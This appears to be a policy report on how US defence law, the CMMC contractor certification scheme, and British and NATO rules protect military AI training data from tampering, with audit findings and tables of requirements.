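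Many people want faster approvals. Carroll (2026) reports in *Outpaced* that critics call the authorisation process slow, duplicative and ineffective, and describes federal compliance as a major barrier between soldiers and the best commercial technology. According to Courtney in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a January 2026 memorandum from the defence secretary includes a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement. Congress has also mandated timelines for officials who authorise cloud services. Automating routine scans would save time without much risk. Checking a rare class by hand is harder to speed up, and an official with a deadline may be tempted to skip it.

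An overlay is a ready-made selection of security controls for one kind of system, and more specific overlays for AI would help. In 2024 David McKeown, then DoD's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that DoD's first AI overlay was "a little bit more vague about what to look for" than its others. NIST proposed a series of AI overlays in August 2025. One of those planned covers fine-tuning predictive models and would suit a vehicle classifier well.

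### What Congress ordered in December 2025

The US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) orders an AI security policy for the whole Department of Defense (DoD), and U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework for the AI that DoD buys.

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
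|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow the rules | DoD | Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for DoD |
| Tampering it names | Altered models, malicious model files, supply-chain attacks | Data poisoning, counterfeit parts, insider threats, tampering with AI systems |
| What DoD must produce | A policy, and a review of current practice | A framework, then contract rules that enforce it |
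| Deadline | 16 June 2026 for the policy, 31 August for the report on the review | 16 June 2026 for a status update, none for the framework |

Section 1512 requires the policy to cover testing, auditing and monitoring to protect AI systems from corruption and unauthorised manipulation, terms that could easily include false labels. The section does not name data poisoning, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists it among the section's subjects.

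Section 1513 is more useful for training data. It defines the technology to protect as everything that goes into a model, including source code, weights, training data and evaluation software. A contractor that signed the finished model but left the label file open to everyone would probably fall short of rules based on that definition. The strictest level must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress also told DoD to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so contractors will have grounds to argue for lighter rules.

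It isn't publicly clear whether DoD issued the section 1512 policy by 16 June or has issued it since, though it may have done so without publishing it. Progress on the contractor framework is equally unclear. *Binders won’t stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the summer, notes that the deadline for the status update had passed but doesn't say whether Congress received one. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, another Washington Examiner opinion piece, appeared about three weeks before the August report was due, so it can't show whether DoD delivered that report.

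The section 1512 policy has to include training requirements, and DoD has made some of its training plans public. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a senior official announced that AI will become a mandatory part of training for DoD's cybersecurity staff. The official also said the department was 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. Vincent doesn't connect the training to the new law, so DoD may have planned it anyway.

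Other sections of the act could help in time. According to the Congressional Research Service, a team will write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements, and a task force will set standards for isolated environments where DoD can train and test AI. The act also requires NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other states.

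### Certifying contractors

Congress wants DoD to build the section 1513 framework onto existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). DoD created CMMC in 2020, after its Inspector General found that contractors weren't consistently following security rules already in their contracts. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three CMMC levels for the roughly 200,000 companies that supply the department.

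| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | 110 | The company or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 110 + 24 | A DoD assessment centre, every three years |

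Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relies on self-assessment. Phase II would have brought in outside assessors for many Level 2 contracts a year later. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (2026) suspended Phase II and ordered a review of the whole programme.

Contractors still have to follow the security clauses in their contracts, according to *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Programme managers can still require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, according to *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, a summary by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig. During the pause, DoD plans to check some companies itself.

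The review was meant to take 60 days. By 27 October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). DoD therefore has to design the AI framework while one of its main foundations is being revised.

### The dispute over outside assessors

DoD's main argument for the suspension is that CMMC would drive companies away. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. GAO reports that DoD estimates the cost of a single assessment at $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. For a labelling firm with yearly sales of $2 million, a $100,000 assessment would cost 5 per cent of sales, not including the cost of fixing any problems.

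Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, also objects that an assessment shows a company's security only on the day of the check. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes Davies as saying "Compliance doesn't equal security." Davies says more than half of the over 1,100 responses to DoD's request for comments supported the pause and some reform. These responses are weak evidence about whether the scheme works, since the companies that bear the cost had the most reason to write in. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that universities also asked for more flexible requirements.

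There may not have been enough assessors either. As of December 2025, 92 organisations had permission to carry out Level 2 assessments. Suppose a tenth of DoD's 200,000 suppliers needed one every three years:

20,000 ÷ 3 ÷ 92 ≈ 72 assessments a year for each organisation

GAO found that DoD hadn't documented how it would deal with a shortage. DoD agreed to document this, but suspended Phase II four months later.

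Arrington (2026), a former DoD chief information officer, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the scheme's survival. It rejects the criticism that the scheme is bureaucratic, on the grounds that private companies do the assessing, but it supports cutting unnecessary costs and duplicate paperwork. Assessors have also asked how DoD will now prove that companies follow the rules.

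Phase II would have changed who checks companies' compliance, but not what companies have to do. A company that lies in a self-assessment risks a fraud case, but a company can also make an honest mistake because it misunderstands its own network. DoD could avoid assessing every small manufacturer by requiring outside checks only for companies that label data or train models for target recognition, which are a small share of its suppliers.

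### How much CMMC does for integrity

CMMC sorts companies by how sensitive their information is, so it is mainly a scheme for keeping information secret. Many of its requirements also make tampering harder. A Level 2 company must control logins, separate duties, protect its logs and scan for malware, all of which would hinder an outsider trying to edit a label file.

For stored data, NIST SP 800-171, the standard behind Level 2, requires companies to protect confidentiality, so an encrypted drive is enough and a signed manifest isn't required. Level 3 does require companies to verify essential software with signatures or a hardware root of trust. Level 3 includes 24 of the 35 extra requirements in a related NIST publication. One of the 11 left out is a second person's authorisation for critical operations.

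The levels also fit public data badly. A firm that labels open-source photographs of tanks may handle no controlled information, so its contract might call for only the 15 basic requirements, however much harm false labels could do.

Davies similarly criticizes CMMC for concentrating on data and ignoring the machines on a production line. As with those machines, an attacker can ruin what a training server produces without stealing anything. If DoD builds the section 1513 framework on CMMC, it should set a contractor's level partly by how much damage a faulty model could do, and add requirements for signed datasets, independent labels for rare classes and verified training runs.

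### British and NATO rules

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Unlike DoD's guide, its first part is a directive that defence staff must follow. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Each major part of the ministry also names a senior officer responsible for the use of AI.

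The British approach gives more weight to accountability, and DoD's guide gives more detail. A British team knows who is accountable for a bad model, but it can't work out from the principle that a system must be "secure" whether to digitally sign the label file. An American team has about 200 controls to choose from and may choose badly. Britain has also moved away from having a separate accreditor approve each system. Under Secure by Design, introduced in 2023, the people who run a project are responsible for its cyber risk throughout its life. They know the dataset better than an outside official would, but they also have a delivery date to meet.

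In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under the principle of reliability, members should test the security and robustness of AI throughout its life, and another principle covers traceability. These are political commitments, and each country still decides whether its own systems are safe to use, so NATO can't stop a member from fielding a model trained on unsigned data.

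The joint data security guidance of May 2025 is probably the most specific advice that Britain shares with the United States, but it is voluntary. Partners in a joint project could make its main measures binding by writing them into their agreement.

### What auditors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) examined the security of AI projects in the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force, and at two contractors. It found weaknesses at all six.

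| Weakness | Military services (of 4) | Contractors (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong passwords not enforced | 2 | 1 |
| Sessions stayed unlocked too long | 1 | 2 |
| No reports of system activity | 2 | 1 |
| Missing physical security controls | 3 | 2 |
| Incomplete virus scans | None reported | 1 |
| Irregular scans for known flaws | None reported | 1 |

These are basic failures. A project that doesn't record activity has little chance of finding out who changed 48 labels, however good its cryptography.

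A Marine Corps analyst told the auditors that there was no threat because the systems weren't connected to the internet and the people on the project were trusted. The auditors replied that an authorised person could still commit sabotage. An Air Force scientist justified weaker logins partly on the grounds that the project used open-source data available to anyone, but public data still needs protection from tampering.

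The Inspector General blamed the services for not continually checking whether their controls worked. It blamed the agencies that hired the contractors for not verifying compliance before awarding the contract or during the work. The finding about the agencies is some of the best evidence for outside assessment, though it comes from only two companies. When the report came out, the auditors had closed 3 of their 34 recommendations, while 23 had an agreed remedy and 8 did not. The Navy disagreed with the finding on physical security.

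The audit is more than six years old and covered only six organisations, so its figures are a poor basis for estimating how many DoD projects are insecure today. It also describes the danger mainly as theft of AI technology. The auditors checked passwords, scans and locks, but not whether anyone signed the training data or reviewed the labels.

More recent reports deal with management. In November 2024, the DoD Inspector General's press release for *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* announced that DoD's central AI office was overdue in producing its AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. GAO's 2026 report found that DoD's plans for CMMC met six of seven tests of a good strategy and partly met the seventh, on outside factors.

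According to GAO, the CMMC office would like about 113,000 of the people who buy equipment and set contract requirements to take an introductory course within a year of the programme's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 had finished it. The course was voluntary and only seven months old, so the number has probably risen a lot. But a contracting officer who doesn't know the scheme could easily assign a labelling firm the wrong CMMC level.

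### Missing evidence on development environments

None of these audits measured how many military training datasets have signed manifests, how often a second person labels the rare classes, how many training servers check their data before a run, or how often authorising officials refuse an AI model. The files that could provide these figures aren't normally public, because a list of unresolved weaknesses would help an attacker.

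DoD could publish overall figures without naming any system. For example, it could report the share of target-recognition models whose training data someone verified immediately before training, and the share that an outside team tested. Auditors could check a sample of the underlying files in secret. The public would know whether programmes use these controls, and an enemy would learn very little about any one model.

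Congress may also ask for better records of failures. A House Armed Services Committee list of proposals for the fiscal 2027 defence act includes a DoD programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If the programme covered training as well as systems in use, a team that found false labels in its training data could report them there, and other teams that used the same labelling firm could check their own data.
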